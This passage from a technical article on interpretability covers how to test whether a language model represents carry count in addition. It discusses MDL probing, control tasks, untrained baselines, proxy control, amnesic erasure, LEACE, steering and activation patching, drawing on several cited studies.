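*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) allows complex probes but counts their complexity against them. It treats probing as a communication problem between two people. Both have the activations for a set of problems, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But the recipient doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

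One of their two methods, the online code, does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any probe. Both people then fit the same probe to that block and use it to encode the next one, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. With $C$ possible labels, $t_1$ problems in the first block and $p_i$ for the probe fitted after block $i$, the total is

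$$L = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{activations})$$

Suppose we have 1,000 two-column additions and send the first 100 values of $K$ without a probe, at $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits each. If those 100 examples are enough for the probe to predict $K$ almost with certainty, the total is about 160 bits. If the probe is no better than guessing until it has seen 800 examples, the total is about 1,270 bits. Both probes could end up equally accurate, but the shorter code shows that $K$ follows from the activations by a rule that is easy to learn. The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and Voita and Titov found that the two methods largely agreed.

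"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" compared accuracy with code length on Hewitt and Liang's control task. At ELMo's embedding layer, which contains no context, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the variational code needed 267,000 bits to send the random tags and only 163,000 to send the real ones. The paper repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

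Code length is a better measure than accuracy when several probes all come close to 100%, as Yan's carry classifiers did, but it doesn't show why the rule is easy to learn. If a layer cleanly represents the separate carry bits, a probe needs few examples to learn to add them up, so the code for the carry count $K$ will be short even if the layer doesn't represent $K$ itself.

### When a linear probe fails

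A probe can succeed without a feature for $K$, as we have seen, but it can also fail when the information is easy to extract. The linear probe in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* that could not read the first digit of Gemma's answers produced a single number, which the researchers rounded to the nearest digit. They also tried three other designs on the same activations, and all three reached about 92% in the last layers: a circular probe, which reads the digit from an angle, as Levy and Geva's probes did; a classifier with one set of weights per digit; and a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units.

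The small training set can't have been the main reason the regression probe failed, because the other probes had the same 560 examples. It failed because it looked for the digits in order along a straight line, and the network doesn't arrange them that way. The digits are still linearly readable, since the classifier is linear too. That paper calls the classifier logistic regression and uses "linear" only for the regression probe, so a summary that said only "linear probes failed" would be misleading. If a regression for $K$ fails, we should at least try a classifier with one set of weights for each count before saying that the network doesn't represent $K$.

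The researchers also asked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes with a hidden layer could read the operands' digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct answer became highly accurate only in much deeper layers. The researchers argue that if the answer probes had been adding, they should have succeeded wherever the operands were readable.

We can make the same comparison for $K$ by checking whether it becomes readable at the same layer as the digits or later. The argument is only suggestive, because a few hundred examples may be enough for a probe to learn to read a digit but too few for it to learn to add. The deeper layers might also have only rearranged the digits so that addition is easier to learn. The paper concludes that the probes probably refine information about the result that is already present but partial and noisy.

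### Untrained networks

A control task replaces the labels but keeps the network. For the untrained baseline, researchers train the probe on the original labels, using a network of the same design with random weights. Any success there must come from the architecture, the input and the probe.

As we have seen, a linear probe can approximate the carry by combining random units that mix the two operands. With enough of these units, it can compute the carry exactly. One column has only 100 digit pairs, and enough units with random weights and constants will make the activation vectors for these pairs linearly independent. A linear probe can then assign any value to each pair, including the carry bit. The probe still only adds up weighted activations, but together with the random layer it amounts to a nonlinear probe on the digits. This would also explain why random layers helped Alain and Bengio's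 probes on handwritten digits.

A linear probe can predict carry count fairly well even from an untrained transformer. When the weights are small and random, each token usually attends about equally to all the tokens visible to it, so the last token receives roughly the average of the others. If every digit is a separate token, the probe can turn this average into the sum of all the digits, which predicts carry count with an $R^2$ of about $2/3$ on two-column additions. A score at that level could therefore come entirely from the architecture.

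Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers with an untrained baseline, made by passing ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights. A linear probe got 96.3% of the parts of speech right on this random layer and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity separated the two layers more clearly, at 20.6 for the random layer and 31.4 for the trained one. They take this to mean that a probe on the random layer relies more on recognizing words, while a probe on the trained layer has to use something that emerged in training.

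Voita and Titov made a similar comparison for seven properties, again keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and replacing the weights above them. Two of the properties show how much the result can vary:

| Property | Word vectors only | First layer, random weights | First layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Part of speech, code length | 483,000 bits | 273,000 bits | 209,000 bits |
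| Type of phrase, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Type of phrase, code length | 1,181,000 bits | 877,000 bits | 603,000 bits |

For parts of speech, the trained layer improves on the word vectors by 6.5 points. Random weights account for 4.4 of those points, presumably because they mix in the neighbouring words. For types of phrase, they account for only 1.7 of 10.5 points. The architecture's contribution varies by task, so we have to run the random-weight baseline separately for $K$.

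A probing study should therefore report the trained and untrained scores side by side, using the same probe design and the same training problems. Reporting how much of the untrained network's error the trained one removes also helps. If $R^2$ for $K$ is 0.80 without training and 0.90 with it, the gain of 0.10 is half of the variance left to explain. The comparison needs several untrained networks, because any one may be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal hypothesis test and reports that, for probing, the test eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar.

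Training may improve the score for $K$ indirectly, by making the digits easier to read. We can check by comparing the gain for $K$ with the gain for the scrambled counts described above. If training improves both equally, it has made the digits clearer without doing anything specific to carrying. The comparison with an untrained model also depends on which weights we randomize. If the trained embeddings already arrange the digits by size, we will attribute that arrangement to the input if the baseline keeps those embeddings, and to training if it replaces them.

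### A procedure for carry count

The following steps test the claim that training has made $K$ in particular easy to read. Passing them all is necessary but not sufficient, because a network that stores only the separate carry bits could also do so. Every step should use the same problems and the same measure of success. Problems that differ only in the order of the numbers, such as 47 + 85 and 85 + 47, should go into the same set, whether training or test.

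1. **Constant guess.** Always predict the average or the most common count. The claim fails if the probe does no better.
2. **Raw digits.** Fit the same kind of probe to the digits of the problem, without the network. The claim fails if the activations give no higher score.
3. **Shuffling within lengths.** Shuffle $K$ among problems with the same number of columns and retrain the probe. The claim fails if the real labels give no higher score.
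4. **Scrambled digits.** Count the carries after each of at least twenty random permutations of the digits, and train a probe for each of these counts. The claim fails if the score for $K$ is within their range.
5. **Untrained networks.** Repeat the experiment on several networks with random weights. The claim fails if the trained network's score is within their range, or if training improves the scrambled counts as much as it improves $K$.
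6. **Code length.** Compare the number of bits needed for $K$ with the number needed for the scrambled counts. The claim fails if $K$ needs as many, even if its final accuracy is higher.
7. **Other probe designs.** If the probe fails, try a classifier, a circular probe and a probe with a hidden layer. The claim that $K$ is absent fails if any of them succeeds and also passes the steps above.

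## Telling carry count apart from what varies with it

If a probe for $K$ passes every step of this procedure, training has made something related to carrying easy to read, but it could still be the longest carry chain, the sum of the digits or another correlate listed earlier. To find out which, we need problems on which $K$ and these correlates differ, or statistics that make up for the lack of such problems. As before, calculations without a cited source are original and assume that all digits are equally likely.

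### Matched problems

The simplest test compares a probe's output on two problems that match on one quantity and differ on another. For example, 555 + 555 and 999 + 001 both have $K = 3$, but the longest chain covers one column in the first and three in the second. The probe should give the same output for both problems if it reads $K$ and different outputs if it reads chain length.

The problems 27 + 34 and 24 + 73 contain the same four digits, which sum to 16. But 27 + 34 = 61 has a carry from the units, while 24 + 73 = 97 has none. A probe that tracks only the digit sum gives the same output for both.

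A probe that relies on a proxy still outputs values of $K$, because the researcher trained it to predict $K$. The table shows what a linear regression would predict from one proxy alone, after training on random additions with the same number of columns.

| Addition | True $K$ | Prediction from longest chain | Prediction from digit sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555 + 555 | 3 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| 999 + 001 | 3 | 4.12 | 1.55 |
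| 27 + 34 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 24 + 73 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

Neither pair is enough by itself. The chain-length probe does well on the two-digit pair. The digit-sum probe gives similar answers for the two problems in the three-digit pair, as a probe that tracked carry count would, although both answers are much too low. Any two problems also differ in many other ways, so a test needs hundreds of pairs of each kind and should measure the average difference within pairs.

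The three-digit pair isn't perfectly matched either, because the operand digits sum to 30 in one problem and 28 in the other. Replacing 999 + 001 with 386 + 616 = 1002 fixes this, since that problem also has a chain of three and its operand digits sum to 30. The identity $9K = s(a) + s(b) - s(a+b)$ then guarantees that the answers have the same digit sum too. In the two-digit pair, the operand digits stay the same while $K$ changes by 1, so the answer's digit sum has to change by 9, here from 7 to 16. This pair therefore can't rule out a probe that reads the answer's digits in a late layer, where the answer may already be available.

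Carry bits are even harder to separate from $K$, because problems with the same carry bits always have the same $K$. Pairs like 38 + 26 and 83 + 62, which have one carry each but in different columns, can show that a probe weights the columns equally, but a probe that adds up separate carry bits would also pass that test.

A probe for carry count could also be tracking a quantity that varies continuously. *The Shape of Addition* trains probes for the carry into a digit and also for a "carry potential", a number that models how arithmetic value builds up from the context. To separate carry count from a quantity like this, we could compare 25 + 35 with 29 + 39. Both have one carry, but the units digits add up to 10 in the first and 18 in the second.

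### Balanced sampling

About 17% of random three-column additions have no carries, 36% have one, 34% have two and 14% have three. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) corrects for this skew by training a small model on 10,000 additions, with roughly 2,500 for each carry count from 0 to 3. The model learned to add more accurately from this balanced set than from random samples. In a probing experiment, the same sampling lowers the best score of a constant guess from 36% to 25% and stops the common counts from dominating the probe's fit.

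We can also keep the random sample and give the rarer cases more weight, as Dalton did when fitting probes for carry bits. These weights only affect training, so if the test problems are still unbalanced, we have to compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label among them.

Balancing $K$ does not remove its proxies and can strengthen them. In two-column additions, balancing the three counts raises the $R^2$ of the digit sum for $K$ from 0.67 to 0.71, because a larger share of the problems then have zero or two carries. Yan's datasets, each balanced for the carry in one column, have the same weakness. If the digits are otherwise random, the two units digits sum to 12.7 on average when they produce a carry and to 6 when they don't.

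Long chains also remain rare. Only 0.45% of random three-column additions have a chain of three, and balancing $K$ raises this to 0.8%. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore balanced chain length by drawing a length, with every length equally likely, and then a random problem containing such a chain. Their transformers had failed on additions that were longer than those in training and had the longest possible chain (381 + 619 is a short example). With the balanced training data, the models could solve such problems even when they wrote the answer in the normal order, highest digit first.

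To remove digit sum as a proxy, we would need equal numbers of problems with each carry count $K$ at every digit sum, which is only partly possible. Two-column additions with no carries have digit sums of at most 18, and those with two carries have digit sums of at least 19. We can compare zero carries with one at sums from 10 to 18, and one with two at sums from 19 to 27, but we can't compare zero with two at the same digit sum. A regression that controls for digit sum across the whole range has to extrapolate to make that comparison.

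### Statistical control

Matching becomes impractical when there are many proxies, so researchers often adjust for them instead. The classic tool is partial correlation. We predict both the probe's output $P$ and the true $K$ from the proxy $Z$ by linear regression, and then correlate what is left of each. From the ordinary correlations $r$, this is

$$r_{PK \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{PK} - r_{PZ}\, r_{KZ}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PZ}^2)(1 - r_{KZ}^2)}}$$

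Suppose the digit sum $Z$ has a correlation of 0.82 with carry count $K$, and two probes each have a correlation of 0.80 with $K$. The first probe has a correlation of 0.98 with $Z$, and its partial correlation with $K$, controlling for $Z$, is about zero. The second probe outputs $K$ plus random noise, so its correlation with $Z$ is only 0.66, and its partial correlation with $K$ is about 0.6.

Partial correlation starts from a finished probe, which might have used the proxy simply because it was easier to read. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the proxy to the probe instead. They train one probe on the proxy $B$ alone and one on $B$ together with the activations $h$, and report

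$$\text{score}(B, h) - \text{score}(B)$$

This differs from the usual comparison with a baseline, which is $\text{score}(h) - \text{score}(B)$. Suppose a layer contains only the last two digits of the answer. A linear regression on that layer predicts $K$ with an $R^2$ of $1/3$, while the operand digits alone give $2/3$. The usual comparison gives $-1/3$, which suggests that the layer adds nothing. But the layer and the operand digits together determine $K$ exactly, so conditional probing gives $+1/3$. The layer doesn't contain $K$ itself, so a positive result shows only that the layer adds information to the chosen baseline.

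Hewitt and colleagues measured gains in information, counting only the uncertainty that the best probe in a chosen family, such as linear probes, can remove. A network can therefore increase this information by making something easier for those probes to read. They used the measure to examine a question from Hewitt and Liang's work, whether ELMo's first layer looks better than its second for parts of speech only because words are easier to identify there. With the usual comparison, the first layer contributed 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditioning on the word vectors changed these figures to 0.22 and 0.20, so about half the difference disappeared. In RoBERTa, a transformer, the part-of-speech information that word vectors lack also lasted into deeper layers than the usual comparison had suggested.

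Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activations from all the candidate features at once. They fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, and measure the share of variance in the activations it leaves unexplained. They then remove one feature at a time and refit. The increase in unexplained variance is that feature's contribution beyond all the others.

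Removing features from an encoding probe can give very different results from decoding. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, a decoding probe could still recover speech sounds fairly well, but removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe made almost no difference. Removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. In a text model, grammatical features contributed even when the regression also included word features, which is evidence against the view that probes for grammar only detect words.

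In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. They looked at the shape, such as a spiral, that the values of each quantity form in the activations. They then removed the directions associated with related quantities and counted the shape as inherited if the evidence for it didn't grow. They counted it as inherited in 81% of 1,330 tests, and in all 217 tests of carries and answer digits.

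But the last result was partly guaranteed, because these quantities are functions of others on the list. Kumar and colleagues say that an inherited verdict is expected for the units digit of a product, which the product of the two units digits determines. The same problem affects every method here if we control for all the carry bits. Once we know them, $K$ has no variation left, so conditional probing gives zero whatever the network does. Removing $K$ from an encoding probe that also includes the bits changes almost nothing, because $K$ is a weighted sum of them.

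We could instead give the encoding probe a separate yes-or-no feature for each count. In two-column additions, "$K$ is 2" is not a weighted sum of the two bits, so if it helps predict the activations, they contain more than two independent bits. However, the activations could instead represent "both columns carry", which is equivalent to "$K$ is 2" with two columns but not with three.

### When control fails

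All of these methods can go wrong if we measure the proxy badly. If a probe reads only a proxy that correlates at 0.82 with $K$, and our measurement of the proxy correlates at 0.9 with its true value, the probe's partial correlation with $K$ is still 0.53 after we control for the measured proxy. Conditional probing would count the unmeasured part of the proxy as information that the activations add about $K$, and the encoding probe would attribute some of that part's effect to $K$. We can calculate digit sums and chains exactly, but a model's error rate estimated from ten attempts per problem would be a poor control. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the features for words were vectors from another model, so some of the effect attributed to grammar may come from facts about words that those vectors miss.

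A nonlinear relationship has a similar effect. In a one-column addition, the sum of the two digits completely determines the carry, but a linear adjustment for that sum leaves a third of the carry's variance. A probe could then appear to detect carrying beyond the digit sum when it is only reading a nonlinear function of that sum. A linear regression baseline in conditional probing has the same problem. Treating each of the 19 possible sums as a separate category solves it. For an encoding probe, the equivalent is to enter digits as categories, because a linear regression on their numerical values can't reproduce digits arranged in a circle, and $K$ might account for some of the variance the regression misses.

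If $K$ causes the proxy, controlling for the proxy removes some of the effect we are looking for. For example, the extra digit in the answer to a two-column addition is the carry out of the tens column, so if we control for that digit, a perfect probe for $K$ will seem to detect only the units carry. Similarly, if a network uses $K$ to set its confidence, controlling for confidence could remove the evidence that the network represents $K$. The encoding probe would attribute some of $K$'s effect to confidence, and $K$ could appear to contribute very little. It is therefore safer to control for properties of the input than for anything that comes later.

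Researchers can make this mistake just by selecting problems, without running a regression. Kumar and colleagues analyse only additions that the model answered correctly and make no claim about the others, which suits their question. But if errors depend on $K$, dropping the wrong answers undoes any earlier balancing and changes how $K$ relates to its proxies. We should at least balance the problems again afterwards.

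### The best score without the target

Sometimes we can avoid these adjustments by calculating the highest accuracy possible from the proxy alone. In two-column additions, 633 of the 10,000 problems have a digit sum of 16. Of these, 392 have one carry and 241 have none, so the best guess is one. Making the best guess for every digit sum gets 74.4% of all carry counts right, and no probe that uses only the digit sum can do better, however complex it is. If the proxy is the longest carry chain, the limit is about 80%. A probe with 90% accuracy must be using more than either proxy alone, though it might be combining the two.

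A 2026 experiment applied this idea to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using transcripts of about 4,000 simulated login sessions. Three failed attempts lock the account, but the transcripts never mention the lock, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two. A linear probe correctly identified which of six states a session was in, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked", 88.6% of the time.

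In many sessions, the list of events is enough to work out the state. In others, the order also matters, since logging in and then out leaves a different state from logging out and then in. On these ambiguous cases, a method that knew every event but not the order could be right at most 60.4% of the time. The probe was right 80.8% of the time, so it must have used information about order. This doesn't show that the model represents the state, because a simple proxy such as "the last event was a login" also depends on order.

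The probe failed where the task required counting. When the researchers restricted the ambiguous cases to "two failures" and "locked", it was right 50.8% of the time. It correctly classified 82% of "two failures" cases immediately after the failed attempt, but only 10% after five to eight uneventful turns, usually labeling them "locked". Over the same interval, its accuracy on "locked" rose from 59% to 96%. The probe seems to have used the time since the last failure as a proxy for the number of failures. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't store the count, but they only used linear probes, so the model could store it in a form that linear probes can't detect.

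The 60.4% limit in the login experiment applies to every possible method that ignores order. Such a strict limit is harder to get for ordinary text. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained probes to sort educational questions into six levels of cognitive demand. The probes reached about 90%, compared with 73% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. But 73% is only what one classifier achieved, and a better one might have scored higher on the same text.

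### Whose error is it?

When a probe is wrong, the model may have represented the wrong value, or its activations may have contained no clear value, leaving the probe's output a guess. In the login experiment, researchers tested this by training two new probes on separate halves of the training data and comparing them on the cases that the original probe got wrong. If the activations contained a definite but incorrect state, both new probes should predict it. They agreed in only 34% of these cases, and in at most 62% for any pair of states that the original probe confused. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the original probe, although it had made them with 79% to 93% confidence.

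Disagreement between the probes is fairly good evidence that there was no stable signal to find, although training each on only half the data would itself cause some disagreement. Agreement is harder to interpret. Two probes that both rely on the digit sum would predict about 1.8 carries for 555 + 555, which rounds to two, when the correct count is three. Their shared error could then be mistaken for a miscount by the model.

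### Training and testing on different problems

A stricter test is to train the probe only on problems where $K$ and its proxy agree and test it on problems where they differ. For example, we could train on three-column additions in which all the carries belong to one chain, so $K$ always equals the length of the longest chain, and then test on problems like 555 + 555. The probe should output 3 if it tracks $K$ and 1 if it tracks chain length.

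If the probe outputs 3, this is good evidence that it doesn't track chain length. Carry count $K$ and chain length both fit the training problems perfectly, so the labels didn't favour $K$. The result doesn't exclude quantities that equal $K$ in both sets, such as the sum of the carry bits, which always equals $K$.

The probe might fail because the activations don't contain $K$, or because they contain both $K$ and chain length and the probe learned chain length, which was easier to read. The network might also represent $K$ differently on the new problems, or be unable to solve them, as Zhou and colleagues' models were on long chains. It helps to check the network's answers first. If they are right, we can see whether the probe's errors follow chain length, and train another probe on a mixture of both kinds of problem. If that probe succeeds on held-out problems of both kinds, $K$ was decodable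 and the original probe had learned the proxy.

We can also change what the network has to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense was of no use for the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present tense in new sentences with 82.2% accuracy in their simplest model, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors the models started with, since it fell to around 60% when these were random. That was still above the 50% of a constant guess, and whether the model had needed tense still made no difference.

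For carry count $K$, we could train one small transformer on all kinds of additions and another on the same number of additions without carries. This is a better baseline than random weights, because the second network also has to learn to represent digits. If a probe predicts $K$ equally well from both networks, its accuracy doesn't depend on the first network having learned to carry.

If the first network does better, the reason may be that it learned to carry, but it still might not use $K$. Ravichander and colleagues also trained models to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The extra letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy far above chance. Smaller models retained less of this information but did the task just as accurately.

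## Changing the activations to test whether the quantity is used

To test whether a network uses a quantity, researchers can change the quantity inside the network while it runs and see whether the output changes as expected. This is more direct than comparing models of different sizes. Researchers change the quantity by erasing it, pushing the activations along a chosen direction, or copying part of the activations from one problem to another.

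### Erasing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model needs a property for its task, removing the property from the activations should make the model worse at that task. For a probe with weights $w$, the simplest removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

after which the probe gives the same reading for every input. Another probe can usually still find the property along a different direction. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the model then runs on what is left.

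They applied this to six grammatical properties in the last layer of BERT, which has to name the word at each position. With the word visible in the input, BERT is right 94% of the time. Three of the properties show the range of results:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
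| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily identify where phrases start, but removing this information from the activations did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt performance.

The last column is a control, because removing anything may hurt the model. For grammatical role, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. In another control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the part after the edit. Accuracy returned to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so for grammatical role they had removed more than they intended.

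Removing a property from one layer shows little about the effect of removing it from others. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, removing phrase starts from some of the middle layers did lower its accuracy slightly. Later layers can also recompute a removed property from what remains, because the edit removes only the information that linear probes can read. After the researchers removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

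*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probing with a formula for the smallest edit, in average squared distance, that leaves linear probes no better than a constant guess. The edited activations must have zero covariance with the target. The method also works for a numerical target such as $K$ if we score probes by squared error, and for a single number the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot s}\, s$$

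Here $\mu$ is the average activation vector, $w$ is the regression probe for $K$, and $s$ contains each activation's covariance with $K$. The probe estimates $K$ from the activations' component along $w$, but the edit moves the activations along $s$, the direction in which they tend to shift when $K$ changes. The two directions can differ a lot because the probe's weights also have to cancel out other quantities that vary along $s$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the simpler method of removing a single steering direction is equivalent to this one if the activations are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variances.

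The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. To remove part of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and the repeated probes removed 360. Removal hurt the model most at layer 6 with the repeated probes and at layer 11 with LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing those the repeated probes had found. This did not happen with LEACE.

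Even LEACE guarantees zero covariance only over the whole set of problems. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter condition that must hold within each stratum of the task. For addition, a linear probe could still read $K$ among short problems and among long ones if its covariance with the activations has opposite signs in the two groups and cancels out overall.

Carry count has a worse problem, which neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would detect. Suppose a network stores only the two carry bits of a two-column addition, $u$ for the units and $t$ for the tens, and uses each to write a digit. If all digits are equally likely, erasing $K = u + t$ with the formula above gives

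$$u' \approx 0.47 + \frac{u - t}{2}, \qquad t' \approx 0.47 - \frac{u - t}{2}$$

For 52 + 23, which has no carries, and 47 + 85, which has two, both activations end up at about 0.47. The network can no longer distinguish the two cases and will get at least one of them wrong, even though it never used the total $K$. Removing a random direction would do much less damage, so the result passes the first control. It also passes the second, because $K$ and $u - t$ together determine both bits, and restoring $K$ therefore restores them. Damage from erasing $K$ is thus not evidence that the network uses a count.

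### Steering

Steering adds the same vector to the activations on every problem:

$$h' = h + \beta v$$

where $v$ is the chosen direction and $\beta$ the strength of the push. If we steer the same network along its probe for $K$, we raise both carry bits at once. While it computes 52 + 23, a strong enough push would add a carry into the tens and another into the hundreds, turning 75 into 185. The model might also become less confident, so a drop in confidence is only evidence about $K$ if the answer stays the same.

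Almost any large change to the activations will affect the output, so researchers compare the effect of changing the chosen direction with the effect of changing random ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a study of models trained on both text and images. They removed the direction from the average image activation to the average text activation while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following navigation instructions on a described grid fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6.

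Random directions of equal length are a weak comparison because the activations may vary little along them, in which case removing them changes little. Zhang and colleagues therefore also chose random directions whose removal took away as much of the activations' squared length as removing the image-text direction did. In one block of layers, removing the image-text direction lowered performance on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on the logical task. For the matched random directions, this difference averaged −1.9 points. In two other models, probes could decode spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but none of the directions or larger subspaces the researchers tried there selectively affected spatial tasks.

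### Swapping activations between problems

A steering vector can produce activations that the network would never have on a real problem. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, copies values that the network did produce. To test for the units carry in addition, we could:

1. Run the model on a donor problem, such as 27 + 34, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base problem, 52 + 23, and replace the part that supposedly holds the units carry with the saved values.
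3. Compare the new answer with the prediction. The donor has a carry from the units and the base doesn't, so the answer should change from 75 to 85.

If the swapped part held everything about the donor, the answer would change from 75 to 61. If it held a carry count that only affects confidence, the answer would stay at 75, but the confidence might fall.

The part we swap can be as small as one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this as

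$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

where $v$ has length 1. The edited vector has the donor's value along $v$ and the base's values along every direction perpendicular to it.

If we don't know which direction to swap, distributed alignment search can learn a direction or a subspace of several. We first write down an algorithm the model might use, such as column addition, and use it to predict the output after each swap. The search adjusts the subspace by gradient descent so that swaps within it give the predicted outputs as often as possible. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. It reports that a small network trained to compare pairs of items followed an intuitive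 symbolic algorithm exactly, but with each variable spread over many units. For the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, the accuracy was around 85%, even on problems unlike those used in the search.

Barez and colleagues summarize the difference between the two approaches by saying that erasure tests the effect of removing information, while patching tests whether the information is sufficient for the behaviour. The conclusions we can draw from each method are limited:

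| Method | If the output changes as predicted | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The model needs something that the edit removed, which may be a correlate | The model doesn't need the removed information at that layer, or later layers rebuilt it |
| Steering | Later layers respond to the direction | Later layers ignore it, or the push was too weak |
| Interchange | The swapped part is enough to move the output to the donor's value | Later layers don't read it there, or they have another copy |
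| Learned alignment | Some subspace behaves like the hypothetical variable | No such subspace exists in the layers searched, or the search missed it |

### A decodable quotient that the answer did not depend on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared probes with swaps on a task where they could write down every intermediate quantity. Their networks receive a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and have to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

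$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 is $15 \times 16 + 15$, so with $N = 255$ and $B = 16$ the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 0 for $D = 2$. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base not in the training data.

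One way to evaluate the formula is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. The probe results fitted this method very well. At the token for $D$, a linear probe predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 at the start of the network, and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at layer 2, both before and after rounding. The answer became readable late, at the positions where the network writes it, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ predicted the quotients with an $R^2$ of only 0.50, so the network seemed to have done much of the computation.

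But probes could decode the quantities accurately even from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as accurately as after training. At the token for $D$, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained networks' $R^2$ for the quotients and a perfect score. As with carries, a probe can combine the mixtures of inputs that random layers produce, which aren't available to a regression on the raw inputs.

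Darade and Thorat then blocked the answer positions from reading the token for $D$. Doing this at every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, so the networks depended on reading that token. Doing it only from layer 4 onwards left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotients were still readable from the token in those layers.

In the main experiment, they replaced everything that the answer positions read from this token with the corresponding vectors from a donor problem. The quotient depends on all three inputs. If the answer positions read it from this token, a donor with a different $N$, $B$ or $D$ should change the answer in each case. The results were:

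| Donor differs only in | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore used the token for $D$ only to determine which digit to report. A search for the attention connections the networks needed gave a similar result. About a fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and they carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the answer positions mostly separately.

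Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to this route. They did not fully work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, and they say the networks could still compute the quotient there. Their result therefore shows that the answer positions read something other than the quotient from the token for $D$, but it does not show that the networks never divide. The networks were also small and trained on one task, although a 5-layer version behaved the same way.

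A carry-count probe at the last digit of the problem could succeed for the same reason. The model might combine both numbers there in a way that makes $K$ readable, but move only the digits to the answer positions and compute the carries there.

### Incomplete edits and side effects

Darade and Thorat's swap had a very clear effect, but many edits don't do exactly what researchers intend. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how often this happens in BERT. In sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". An edit meant to make the subject plural should completely change the grammatical number of "boy" and leave that of "keys" alone.

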